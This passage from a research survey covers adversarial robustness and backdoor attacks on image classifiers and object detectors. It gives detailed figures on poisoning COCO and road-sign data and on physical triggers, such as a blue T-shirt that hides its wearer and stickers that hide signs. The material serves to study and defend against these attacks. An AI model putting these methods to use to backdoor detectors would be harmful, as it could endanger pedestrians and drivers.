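With RS-FGSM at 8/255, the network has excellent clean accuracy but no robustness to anything stronger than the one-step attack used in training. Grad Align's clean accuracy varied enormously between runs at 8/255 and was 19.3% at 10/255, about what a network would get by always answering "1". Such a network is hard to fool because its answer never changes. The tendency to settle on one answer may also explain why increasing the attack strength gradually at the start of training helps on SVHN. If the attack is too strong before the network has learned to recognize digits, always giving the most common answer is an easy way to reduce the error.

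One-step training can collapse on CIFAR-10 too. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a leading fast method failed in half its runs. With a safeguard added, the method completed all four runs without collapsing and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

SVHN has no leaderboard, so nobody routinely re-tests published defences on it. The teams above used different networks, and not all used the same budget or attack. A reader can compare two CIFAR-10 defences to within about a point, but on SVHN a difference of several points between papers may come from the test conditions.

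### Blur, noise and fog in CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10-C is a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial blur, noise, fog and other damage at five levels of severity. The damage is closer to what bad weather or a cheap camera might do than an adversarial attack is, because it isn't chosen to fool a particular network. A network's score is its accuracy on the damaged images.

On average, adversarial training improves accuracy on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. The undefended network scores 73.46%, while three networks with adversarial training at 8/255 score 76.78%, 80.12% and 82.82%. The best network on these images scores 92.78%, but it comes from work on compressing networks and doesn't appear on the leaderboard for attacks.

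Adversarial training lowers accuracy on some kinds of image corruption. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% correctly. Three adversarially trained networks, with AutoAttack scores of 49.25%, 53.42% and 59.53%, classified 38.8%, 22.0% and 31.1% correctly, respectively. A common explanation is that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out.

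A network's accuracy under attack is a poor guide to its accuracy in bad conditions. If a road camera's developer picked the network with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack, it could do much worse in fog than an undefended network.

### From the 8/255 budget to real attackers

AutoAttack tests a network against an attacker who knows everything about it but can make only small changes to the image. Real attackers are often free to make larger changes but may know nothing about the network beyond its outputs. The phishing attackers whom Vassilev and colleagues describe didn't keep to a pixel budget, and someone who puts a printed patch on an object doesn't need to either.

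The share of real attacks that succeed could therefore be much lower or much higher than the 26% suggested by a robust accuracy of 74%. It could be lower because three of AutoAttack's four methods need the network's internals, which real attackers may not have. It could be higher because defences trained on one kind of change may not resist others. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective kind for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing. Talluri also found no studies in his sample that followed attacks on working systems over time, so there is little evidence on which kinds of change an operator should expect.

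A network that fails the 8/255 test is also unsafe against an attacker with the same knowledge who can make larger changes, because that attacker can make small ones too. The test is therefore a minimum requirement when the attacker knows as much about the network as the test assumes. A network may not need to pass it if the operator keeps the network secret, and passing it doesn't show that the network resists a patch or a crop.

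The other, scientific argument for the test is that the problem has an exact definition, a fixed dataset and a shared set of attacks. Researchers can therefore measure progress, from 44% to about 74%, which they cannot do in the same way for "realistic" attacks. RobustBench also lists uses outside security, such as networks that adapt better to new tasks or whose decisions are easier to interpret. Bartoldson and colleagues see the lack of a strong defence even on such a simple dataset as a reason to doubt that anyone can make much larger models robust.

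Their 727 invalid images show that the definition sometimes requires a label that no longer fits the picture. They suggest leaving those images out of the test. But AutoAttack alters images differently for each network, so a list made for one network may not suit another, and people would have to check the altered images again for every new record.

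## Attacks on object detectors trained on COCO, on screen and in the physical world

A COCO picture usually contains several objects, and an attack on a detector may affect one of them without affecting the others, whereas an attack on a CIFAR-10 network can only change the image's single label. Researchers can therefore use COCO to study questions they can't study with CIFAR, such as whether a trigger on one pedestrian also hides the people nearby, or whether a small sticker still works on a distant car.

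### Four backdoors for detectors

In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) described four backdoors for detectors and tested them on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller dataset with 20 classes. Their attacker publishes a dataset with some altered images and labels and has no access to the victim's training. The trigger is a small, half-transparent chessboard pattern, and the target class is "person". The researchers tested the attacks on Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might contain an object and then names what is in them, and YOLOv3, which does both in one step. The table gives success rates in percent.

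| Attack | Intended effect of the trigger | Training images altered | COCO, Faster R-CNN | COCO, YOLOv3 | VOC, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A "person" appears where there is none | 10 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 98.1 |
| Regional misclassification | The marked object becomes a "person" | 30 | 62.8 | 59.4 | 88.2 |
| Global misclassification | Every object in the image becomes a "person" | 30 | 47.4 | 48.5 | 61.5 |
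| Object disappearance | The marked person vanishes | 20 | 80.0 | 57.4 | 67.3 |

Making the detector report a person who isn't there was easiest, because it only has to learn to label the chessboard trigger as a person. Making it miss a real person is harder, because the trigger has to cancel out that person's features. Changing the labels of all objects at once is harder still, because the only trigger is in the top left corner of the image, often far from the objects it should affect.

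A chessboard trigger could also make a detector miss a person just by covering part of them. Chan and colleagues tested this on detectors that had no backdoor, and the trigger caused those detectors to miss fewer than 5% of people.

The renaming attack did much worse on COCO than on VOC because COCO has many small objects. The attack can't rename an object that the detector misses, but the success rate still counts that object unless it is already labelled as a person.

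These attacks also use far more poison than the CIFAR experiments. Poisoning 30% of COCO's 2017 training set takes about 35,500 images, compared with 500 in the standard CIFAR-10 test. The number of available examples also affects success. When the target on VOC was sheep instead of people, with only 1% of the images altered, the vanishing attack's success rate fell from 67.3% to 37.2%.

Chan and colleagues also tested transfer learning by training detectors on poisoned COCO data and then on clean VOC data. On Faster R-CNN, the object-generation backdoor still worked 93.8% of the time and the vanishing backdoor 63.0%, but regional misclassification fell to 18.1%. They suggest that misclassification depends on what each class looks like, which differs between the datasets. VOC's "tv" class, for instance, includes computers and monitors, and the trigger made the detector label only 5% of those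 objects as people, compared with 38% of cars. Retraining a downloaded detector on clean data may therefore remove one kind of backdoor and leave another nearly intact.

### One object with two names

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) re-tested the regional misclassification attack in *BadDet+* and found success rates above 99% on COCO. They used the detectors Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DINO, with a blue square in the middle of each object as the trigger. Part of the rise from Chan and colleagues' 62.8% comes from leaving out small objects. The square is a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and must be at least 4 pixels wide, so objects whose shorter side is under 40 pixels were excluded.

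An attack counts as a success here if the detector reports the attacker's chosen label, even if it also reports the true one. The detector often reported both, because it can draw several boxes around one object.

Suppose a test photograph shows a bus, a car, a bicycle and a dog, and the attacker wants the detector to label any object with the trigger "person". The experimenter makes four copies of the photograph and puts the trigger on a different object in each. In all four copies, the detector draws a "person" box around the marked object. For the bus, the car and the bicycle, it also draws a correctly labeled box in the same place, but for the dog it draws only the "person" box.

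To decide whether a box belongs to an object, researchers compare it with the labelled box:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that the two boxes share}}{\text{area that at least one of them covers}}.$$

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the usual threshold is 0.5. Dunnett and colleagues count an object towards the attack success rate if a box with the attacker's name passes this threshold. They count it towards a new measure, the true detection rate (TDR), if a box with the real name does. In the example,

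$$\text{ASR} = \frac{4}{4} = 100\%, \qquad \text{TDR} = \frac{3}{4} = 75\%.$$

These two numbers also limit how many objects the attack can have renamed outright, with the new name present and the old one gone:

$$\text{ASR} - \text{TDR} \;\le\; \text{share renamed outright} \;\le\; 100\% - \text{TDR}.$$

The table applies this to the COCO results, in percent.

| Detector | BadDet: ASR | BadDet: TDR | BadDet: renamed outright | BadDet+: ASR | BadDet+: TDR |
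|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45 | 75.94 | about 24 | 99.28 | 2.78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48 | 44.74 | about 55 | 99.45 | 3.18 |
| DINO | 99.26 | 58.34 | about 41 | 97.27 | 1.54 |

An attack with 99% success on FCOS thus replaced the real class name only about a quarter of the time. Even that figure overstates the attack's effect, because a detector without a backdoor also misses some objects, and the figure counts missed objects as having lost their real name.

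When a detector gives the same object both a wrong label and the correct one, the effect depends on the software that uses the output. A car that brakes for anything labeled "person" would brake for the bus, even if the detector also labels it "bus". But if the attacker wants a car to drive past a stop sign, a correctly labeled box around the sign may be enough to make the car stop.

The researchers attribute the double answers to how detectors learn. FCOS and Faster R-CNN train several boxes on each object, so a false label may not suppress all the boxes with the correct label, whereas DINO trains only one. This explanation fits their results on road signs but not on COCO, where DINO kept the correct label more often than Faster R-CNN did.

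### Why a fall in mAP doesn't show that objects vanished

Some earlier papers judged vanishing attacks by putting the trigger on every object and measuring how far mAP fell. But mAP also falls when a detector draws extra boxes, places boxes slightly wrong or confuses classes, even if every object is still detected. Suppose a test set contains one bus, and the detector finds it but gives three false "bus" boxes higher confidence. Only one of the four boxes is right, so average precision for buses drops from 100% to 25%.

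Dunnett and colleagues found this problem in UBA, a 2023 attack meant to make detectors miss any marked object. The table compares mAP on triggered images with the percentage of marked objects that the detector no longer detected as their true class.

| Detector | UBA: mAP | UBA: objects vanished | BadDet+: mAP | BadDet+: objects vanished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65 | 0.26 | 96.95 |
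| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35 | 0.07 | 98.46 |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88 | 0.86 | 97.59 |

FCOS with the UBA backdoor still found more than 70% of the marked objects, even though its score was 4.89, compared with 37.59 on clean images.

The probable cause is UBA's false labels, which shrink the box of each marked object to zero height and width instead of deleting it. Detectors trained on these labels drew duplicate and phantom boxes near the objects. On Faster R-CNN, UBA also cut mAP on clean images from 37.0 to 20.4, a drop that anyone testing the detector would notice. Deleting the boxes raised clean mAP to 36.6, but the attack then hid only 39.7% of the marked objects.

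Trigger size can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Align, also from 2023, leaves the labels unchanged and puts triggers in the background of training images, so that the detector learns to associate them with the absence of an object. On Faster R-CNN it hid 61.8% of objects when the test trigger had the same fixed size as in training, but only 38.2% when the trigger's size varied with the object's. Training with triggers of random sizes removed the difference. A sticker on a real sign takes up more of the picture as a car approaches, so a test with one fixed trigger size poorly predicts how well the attack would work on a road.

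### What poisoned data can do without control of the training

BadDet+ makes detectors miss or mislabel objects more reliably because its attacker controls the training. Besides altering images and labels, the attacker adds a penalty whenever the detector confidently gives a marked object its correct label. The poisoning rate on COCO is also high, at 50%, or up to about 59,000 images. The attacks it is compared with have neither advantage to this degree, so BadDet+'s higher scores don't show that it would work better for an attacker who can only tamper with data.

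Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate of the older attacks on a dataset of road signs to test whether more poison would make up for the lack of control. More poison made UBA hide more signs but also lowered accuracy on clean images. On FCOS and Faster R-CNN, BadDet's renaming attack still gave signs two names at a poisoning rate of 100%. On DINO and YOLOv5, a later relative of YOLOv3, it mostly replaced the real name once the rate exceeded 50%.

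They conclude that poisoning the training data is not, on its own, a reliable way to attack detectors. For vanishing attacks, they suggest that deleting the labels of a few objects has little influence on training because a detector already treats a huge number of regions as background. Giving an object the wrong class label changes the training signal more directly.

On this evidence, vanishing attacks without control of training are better described as "unreliable" than as ineffective, which is the paper's stronger claim. UBA hid 97.9% of marked objects on DINO with poisoned data alone, although it lowered DINO's clean mAP from 50.4 to 41.6. The version of UBA that deletes the boxes hid 94% of road signs on DINO and lowered clean mAP by only about three points. Control of training isn't always an advantage, since on YOLOv5 plain BadDet renamed 97% of road signs and BadDet+ renamed 92%.

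An attacker can get such control over training when a company outsources it or starts from a downloaded model, though how often this happens is a separate question. Retraining on a little clean data may not remove BadDet+ from a detector. Dunnett and colleagues retrained road-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases the detectors still missed more than 40% of marked signs. Compressing the input images strongly enough to weaken the attack also made the detectors noticeably worse at ordinary detection.

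### From pasted triggers to real road signs

In all these tests, software pasted the trigger into the image. The road-sign experiments also include physical triggers, which a camera captures at various distances and in ambient light.

For *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024), Doan, Nguyen and colleagues filmed traffic signs and vehicles from moving cars and drones, using physical objects as triggers. They found that the usual method of pasting triggers into training images didn't produce effective attacks on detectors in the real world, although it works on classifiers. Gu and colleagues' Post-it trigger had worked on a real stop sign, but they tested it in only one place.

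Doan and colleagues then built an attack called Morphing, which inserts extra objects with triggers into empty parts of the training scenes. They report that it was remarkably successful. Their project page, *MORPHING backdoor attack method and in the wild test dataset*, shows six kinds of sign that detectors miss under attack, including stop, give-way and 80 km/h signs. In other tests, Doan and colleagues made detectors misclassify give-way signs as 110 km/h signs and cars as motorcycles.

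Dunnett and colleagues used the same collection of physical signs to test detectors trained on digitally altered street photographs. Their digital test images came from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, and the trigger was again a blue square. The table gives the percentage of signs with the trigger that the detectors missed, first in digital images and then on physical signs, averaged over three fixed trigger positions.

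| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBA | 62 → 15 | 4 → under 1 | 28 → 27 | 65 → 38 |
| UBA with deleted boxes | 59 → 15 | 4 → under 1 | 94 → 70 | 65 → 36 |
| Morphing | 13 → 15 | 13 → 8 | 64 → 55 | 54 → 51 |
| BadDet+ | 94 → 60 | 95 → 62 | 98 → 85 | 93 → 66 |

UBA's success rate fell by three quarters on FCOS when the attack moved to physical signs, but it hardly fell on DINO. So no fixed factor converts a digital success rate into a physical one, even for the same attack. The physical photographs also show different scenes and signs, so the printed trigger may not explain the whole drop.

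A sign that the detector would have missed anyway counts as a success for the attack. This can't matter much for Faster R-CNN, because UBA's score of about 0.5% leaves little room for ordinary misses. Ordinary misses may account for more of the lower scores on the other detectors.

Morphing was designed for physical signs and kept nearly all of its success on them, but its scores were low to begin with. Dunnett and colleagues tested a slightly different attack from Doan and colleagues, whose report of remarkable success seems to contradict these scores. Dunnett and colleagues trained on different data and changed Morphing so that any marked sign should vanish, not just signs of one chosen class. That harder goal may explain the low scores.

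The trigger's position also mattered. On FCOS, UBA's digital success rate fell from 62% to 33% when the square could be anywhere on the sign, while BadDet+'s fell from 94% to 84%. This is relevant to physical attacks because an attacker may not be able to place a sticker exactly where the trigger was in the training images.

Renaming carried over to physical signs better, at least by the usual measure. Each cell in the next table gives the attack success rate and then the share of signs whose real name the detector still reported, both in percent.

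| Detector | BadDet, digital | BadDet, physical | BadDet+, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93 / 34 | 80 / 81 | 85 / 44 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96 / 86 | 94 / 99 | 90 / 27 |
| DINO | 94 / 6 | 80 / 22 | 82 / 19 |
| YOLOv5 | 97 / 3 | 82 / 22 | 68 / 31 |

The highest success rate on physical signs was BadDet's 94% on Faster R-CNN, but the detector also reported the real name of 99% of the signs, so the attack replaced hardly any names. On DINO and YOLOv5, BadDet gave about 80% of physical signs the attacker's name, and the detectors still reported the real name for only 22%. BadDet used pasted triggers and had no control of the training. Doan and colleagues' conclusion that digital poisoning fails in the real world is therefore too broad, because it does not hold for renaming attacks on these two detectors.

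### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

The highest success rates in real scenes come from an attack on person detection. For *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) bought T-shirts with a cartoon bear for about $3.50 each and chose the blue one as the trigger. They filmed three volunteers in the shirts, split the videos into images and drew a box around everyone except the person in blue. They included people in black and yellow versions of the shirt so that the detector would learn to ignore only people wearing the blue one.

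These 502 images made up about 3% of the training data. The rest came from PASCAL VOC, though the two YOLO detectors started from a version already trained on COCO. The team added another 50 poisoned images taken in poor light or from further away.

They then filmed 17 test videos indoors, outdoors, in a corridor and at the entrance to an underground car park, sometimes with ten or more people in view. None of the people wearing trigger clothing had appeared in the training images. The team left one video out of the averages because everyone in it walked away from the camera, which hid the bear. Across the other 16, the person in the blue shirt went undetected in about 98% of frames on YOLOv3 and 99% on YOLOv4 and CenterNet. YOLOv3's mAP on ordinary VOC images was 86.14 with the backdoor and 86.19 without it, so a normal accuracy test wouldn't have exposed the backdoor.

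In the video of people walking away, which serves as a control, the same detector missed the person in the blue shirt in only 5 of 661 frames, so the high success rates aren't due to a detector that often overlooks people. Blue shirts with other pictures on them hid their wearers in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames in three short videos. The 14.5% result shows that clothing the attacker hadn't chosen could also trigger the backdoor.

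The 17 videos contain about 11,400 frames, but many are nearly identical because the camera recorded 60 frames a second, so the evidence is closer to 17 observations than to 11,400. The attack also had a 100% success rate against all three detectors in two further videos, filmed in an underground cafeteria where the other people didn't know about the experiment. The person in the shirt was less than 4 metres away and almost facing the camera, which made the test easier.

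The choice of training images had a large effect. Without the extra 50 images, YOLOv3's average was 86%, and in one outdoor video with a crowd the attack worked in 58% of frames instead of 100%. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing what the victim's camera will record.

The attack worked much less often on Faster R-CNN. With the same poisoned images, the detector missed the wearer in only 14% of frames on average, and most of that average came from two car-park videos with success rates above 80%. When the team also controlled the training, the average rose to 94%.

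Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer downloads a backdoored CenterNet and trains it on additional COCO images to recognise elephants and stop signs. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 79%. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a backdoor that makes objects vanish can survive further training on clean data, and extends it to a physical trigger.

### Why the T-shirt worked better than the square

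Ma and colleagues hid people from a detector using only poisoned data, at a poisoning rate of about 3%, while Dunnett and colleagues found such attacks unreliable even at much higher rates. The difference most likely comes from the training images. Ma's team photographed the actual shirt on moving people in changing light, so the detector learned from images similar to the test videos. Dunnett's team pasted a clean square into its training images that looked different from the physical triggers.

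The shirt is also a much larger trigger. It covers most of the upper body, whereas the square's width was a tenth of the object's shorter side, up to a maximum of 24 pixels. The shirt has to hide only people, while the square had to hide any kind of sign or, on COCO, objects from any of 80 classes.

Both teams found that poisoned data alone works poorly against Faster R-CNN, but that the attack succeeds when the attacker also controls training. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor result to the detector's two steps. A person without a label counts as background, and Faster R-CNN trains on only a random selection of background regions, so it often skips the poisoned ones.

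This explanation can't be complete, because Chan and colleagues used poisoned data alone to make Faster R-CNN miss 80% of marked people, compared with 57% for the one-step YOLOv3. They altered 20% of COCO's training images instead of 3%, which probably gave Faster R-CNN enough poisoned regions to learn from even if it skipped many. FCOS also works in one step, yet UBA hid only 29% of marked objects from it. The number of steps therefore doesn't reliably predict how a detector will respond to a different attack.

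*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) measured the effect of the poisoning rate for another backdoor that uses clothing patterns. The attack success rate was 57.5% with 1% of the images poisoned, 78.3% at 2%, 85.0% at 5% and only 90.0% at 50%. If the same holds for the blue T-shirt, Ma and colleagues were already near the rate beyond which poisoning more images adds little.

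### Ordinary objects, ink and movement as triggers

Several other teams have moved away from pasted squares. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Detector Collapse* that triggers with a fixed appearance seldom work in real scenes. They instead use objects such as a basketball and include varied pictures of them in training. The attacker controls the training and wants the whole detector to fail. One version of the attack hides every object in view. The other fills the output with false boxes, which also slows the system down because it has to sort through them. An attack success rate for single objects wouldn't measure this delay, which could be dangerous in a moving car.

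*Phantom* uses interactions between objects as the trigger and reports that this also works in physical settings. *DETOUR* (2026) compares detector backdoors by whether they work from several viewing angles and with the trigger anywhere in the image. Chan and colleagues' original tests only partly covered these conditions.

Some of this work also covers vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *FIGhost* (2025) uses fluorescent ink on road signs as a trigger and tests it on two detectors, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN, and on vision-language models that have to name the sign and recommend what the vehicle should do. In a test where the attacker wanted to hide the sign, one answer was that there was no traffic sign. Another described a red, heart-shaped sign with the number 100 on it and still concluded that the vehicle must stop.

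A model that answers in words can describe a sign wrongly and still recommend a safe action. A test that checks only the description would count this as a success for the attacker. Tests of such models therefore need at least two scores, one for the description and one for the recommended action. Tests of renaming attacks on detectors similarly need more than one score.

### Printed patterns that need no backdoor

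An attacker without access to the training can still print a pattern, called an adversarial patch, that confuses a trained detector. The patch doesn't have to stay within the 8/255 budget, but it has to work when a camera captures it.

Ma and colleagues describe an early adversarial patch on a piece of cardboard, which hid the person holding it from the detector, and a later one on a T-shirt. The shirt became considerably less effective with movement, changes in angle or distance, folds in the cloth, and even a different location or wearer. A patch also tends to look odd, because the attacker has to calculate its pattern for a particular detector. A backdoor attack can use almost any shirt as the trigger, but the attacker must first get poisoned images or a tampered model to the victim.

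*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested printed patterns on a commercial product. The team designed altered speed-limit signs without knowing the internals of the car's sign-recognition system, and varied the images at random during the design so that the printed signs would work under different viewing conditions. The signs fooled the system consistently in real driving conditions. The team presents this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The test shows that an attacker could fool a product on the road without its training data or code, but it is seven years old and doesn't show how a current car would react.

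## What theory says about carrying results from one dataset to another

Papers usually describe an attack by its poisoning rate, trigger size or perturbation budget. The same figure can describe a very different attack on another dataset. For example, a 1% poisoning rate covers as many images as a tenth of a class in CIFAR-10, but a whole class in CIFAR-100. The table gives three more examples, with a web dataset of 400 million images and a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels for comparison.

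| Setting | CIFAR-10 | Web dataset or photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate of 0.01% | 50,000 × 0.0001 = 5 images | 400,000,000 × 0.0001 = 40,000 images |
| Patch of 3 by 3 pixels | 9 / 1,024 = 0.88% of the image | 9 / 307,200 = 0.003% of the image |
| Every value changed by 8/255 | (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.7 | (8/255) × √921,600 = 30 |

The last row gives the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values and the photograph has 640 × 480 × 3 = 921,600.

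Anyone who wants to repeat a CIFAR attack on the photograph has to decide what to keep the same. Keeping the patch at 0.88% of the image would make it 52 by 52 pixels. Keeping the Euclidean distance at 1.7 would allow an even change of only 0.46 brightness levels per value, which is too small to store in an ordinary image file because values are rounded to whole levels. Which choice makes the two attacks equally hard depends on the data, and there are several theories about how.

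### Why robustness takes more training images

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. It classified 87% of the unaltered test images correctly, but it resisted attacks on only 47% of the test images, compared with almost all of the training images. They suspected that 50,000 training images were too few, and tested the idea on artificial data simple enough for exact proofs.

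In their model, an "image" $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One class has the average $\theta$ and the other $-\theta$, with entries of about 1 in size, and each image is its class average plus random Gaussian noise:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z.$$

The noise level $\sigma$ can be as large as a constant times $d^{1/4}$. For $d = 3{,}072$, $d^{1/4}$ is about 7.4, so a single entry reveals very little about the class, although all the entries together determine it almost perfectly. A linear classifier multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Schmidt and colleagues prove that one training image, multiplied by its label and used as the weights $w$, is enough for an error of at most 1% with high probability.

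An attacker who can change every entry by up to $\varepsilon$ can shift the total by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. The answer is safe only if

$$y\,(w\cdot x) > \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

With a single training image, the weights are mostly noise of size $\sigma$. The right side is then roughly $\varepsilon d\sigma$, while the left side is about $d$. Averaging $n$ training images shrinks the noise in the weights to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the classifier becomes robust once $n$ exceeds about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, or

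$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

up to a constant. No other method can do much better. Below about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ images, the expected robust error of any learning method is close to 50%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

$\sqrt{d}$ is 55 for CIFAR and 960 for the larger photograph. In this model, achieving the same robustness on images of the larger size would require about 17 times as many training images, while one training image would still be enough for ordinary accuracy.

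However, the gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every entry is $+1$ or $-1$. Rounding each altered entry to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1, so a single training image is again enough. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and building a similar step into the network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A defence that works on MNIST may therefore rely on a property that colour photographs don't have.

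The team also trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same level of ordinary accuracy. SVHN was the most informative because it has more than 600,000 images when its extra digits are included. Ordinary accuracy on SVHN levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

Real photographs aren't class averages with independent noise added. Schmidt and colleagues note that the noise may be smaller in real images, and that a method with prior knowledge of $\theta$ could avoid the lower bound. A large network pretrained on other pictures has some such knowledge, so the formula can't predict how many images it would need. But the general prediction has held on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rose as teams added millions of images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise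 concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

### Are the classes too close together?

More data would not help if images of different classes were so similar that an attacker could turn one into the other within the budget. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked for this by finding the closest pairs of images with different labels. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is also how the 8/255 budget is measured.

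| Dataset | Closest test and training image | Closest pair within the training set | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three images, because one picture appeared twice with different labels and another was extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet, which contains a selection of ImageNet's classes, had a few similar cases.

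Even the closest pair of SVHN images differs by 24 brightness levels in at least one value. The attacker can change each value by up to 8 levels, so the two images stay at least 8 levels apart even if the attacker moves both towards each other.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the budget is below $r$. It gives each image the label of the nearest class. Suppose an attacker moves an image by $\varepsilon < r$. Its distance to its own class is then at most $\varepsilon$, and its distance to every other class is at least $2r-\varepsilon$. Since

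$$\varepsilon < r < 2r-\varepsilon,$$

its own class is still the nearest. Half the distance in the table is 27 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 12 for SVHN, so both leave room for a budget of 8.

To build this classifier, a developer would need every image that could belong to each class. With only the training images, the same rule gives an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which the proof doesn't cover. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that for linear models, even with well-separated classes, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not. A robust classifier can therefore exist and still be very hard to learn from 50,000 images.

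The result also seems to conflict with the estimate by Bartoldson and colleagues that people would get only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images right, because the two use different standards. Yang and colleagues' classifier must label every image within the budget of a horse as "horse", even those that look like a deer to a person. It can do so because the dataset happens to contain no such deer picture.

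Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not every image the classes could contain. The distance they used also makes classes look separated easily, since even two photographs of the same ship would usually differ a lot in at least one value. Larger photographs have more values, so a big difference is more likely. Labels are less reliable in web data, and one picture with two different labels reduces the separation to zero, as happened in SVHN.

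### The same budget on larger images

Several theorems state that adversarial examples become unavoidable as images get larger. They use a property of high-dimensional spaces: if points are spread evenly, nearly all of them are close to the edge of any region that fills less than half the space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate one such result as

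$$P \ge 1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that an attacker can get an image misclassified, $n$ is the number of values in the image and $\gamma$ is the mean squared change per value. $U$ is the highest density of images of that class in the space. If $U$ stays fixed, $P$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If the class fills only a tiny part of the space, $U$ is so large that the right side is negative and the theorem gives no information.

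Real images are of the second kind. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the researchers drew the smallest box they could around each class and found an average volume of about $e^{-0.80n}$ at 32 by 32 pixels and $e^{-2.91n}$ at 96 by 96. These figures are rough because the researchers had to pad each class with edited copies of its images to reach 30,000, but they are so far from the theorem's requirements that more precise figures would hardly change the conclusion. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep-learning theory, also warns that real images are not evenly spread over a high-dimensional sphere.

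Larger images were nevertheless easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks on them, with and without defences. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the smallest and largest sizes, that change fell about sixfold for food photographs and more than twentyfold for a task of identifying which image generator had made a picture. For the food photographs, the square root of the change fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 brightness levels per pixel value.

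These results partly answer the question of what to keep the same. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest. The mean squared change would have fallen 39-fold if the Euclidean distance needed had stayed constant, and not at all if the change per value had stayed constant. For the most robust networks, the fall was between these two amounts. A fixed budget of 8/255 is therefore a harsher test on larger images, and a fixed Euclidean distance is a milder one. RobustBench is right to use a smaller budget for ImageNet, 4/255, though these experiments don't show that halving the budget is the right adjustment.

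These results don't provide a single conversion factor either. For an undefended ResNet-50 on the generator task, the mean squared change fell about 130-fold. The smallest images also had four times the area of CIFAR's, and the attacks could change individual values by any amount. The researchers leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or from how the networks are built.

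### Which datasets resist poisoning

For poisoning, the most developed theory concerns linear models and attacks that try to lower overall accuracy. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noticed that the best attacks did great damage on some datasets and almost none on others, even without a defence. Their attacker knows the clean data and the training method, and adds examples equal in number to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training set.

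A linear model with weights $w$ turns each example $x$ into a single number, $w\cdot x$, so the whole dataset can be laid out on a line. Suya and colleagues measure three things on it. Separability (Sep) is the distance between the averages of the two classes:

$$\mathrm{Sep}=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot x \mid y=-1]-\mathbb{E}[w\cdot x \mid y=+1]\,\big|.$$

The standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread within a class. Size is the length of the stretch where the attacker may place examples. If $C$ is the set of permitted examples,

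$$\mathrm{Size}=\max_{x\in C} w\cdot x-\min_{x\in C} w\cdot x.$$

A dataset should resist poisoning if its classes are far apart compared with both their spread and the attacker's room. The bound behind this is

$$\text{error after the best attack}\;\le\; L(h_c)+\epsilon\,\ell(\mathrm{Size}),$$

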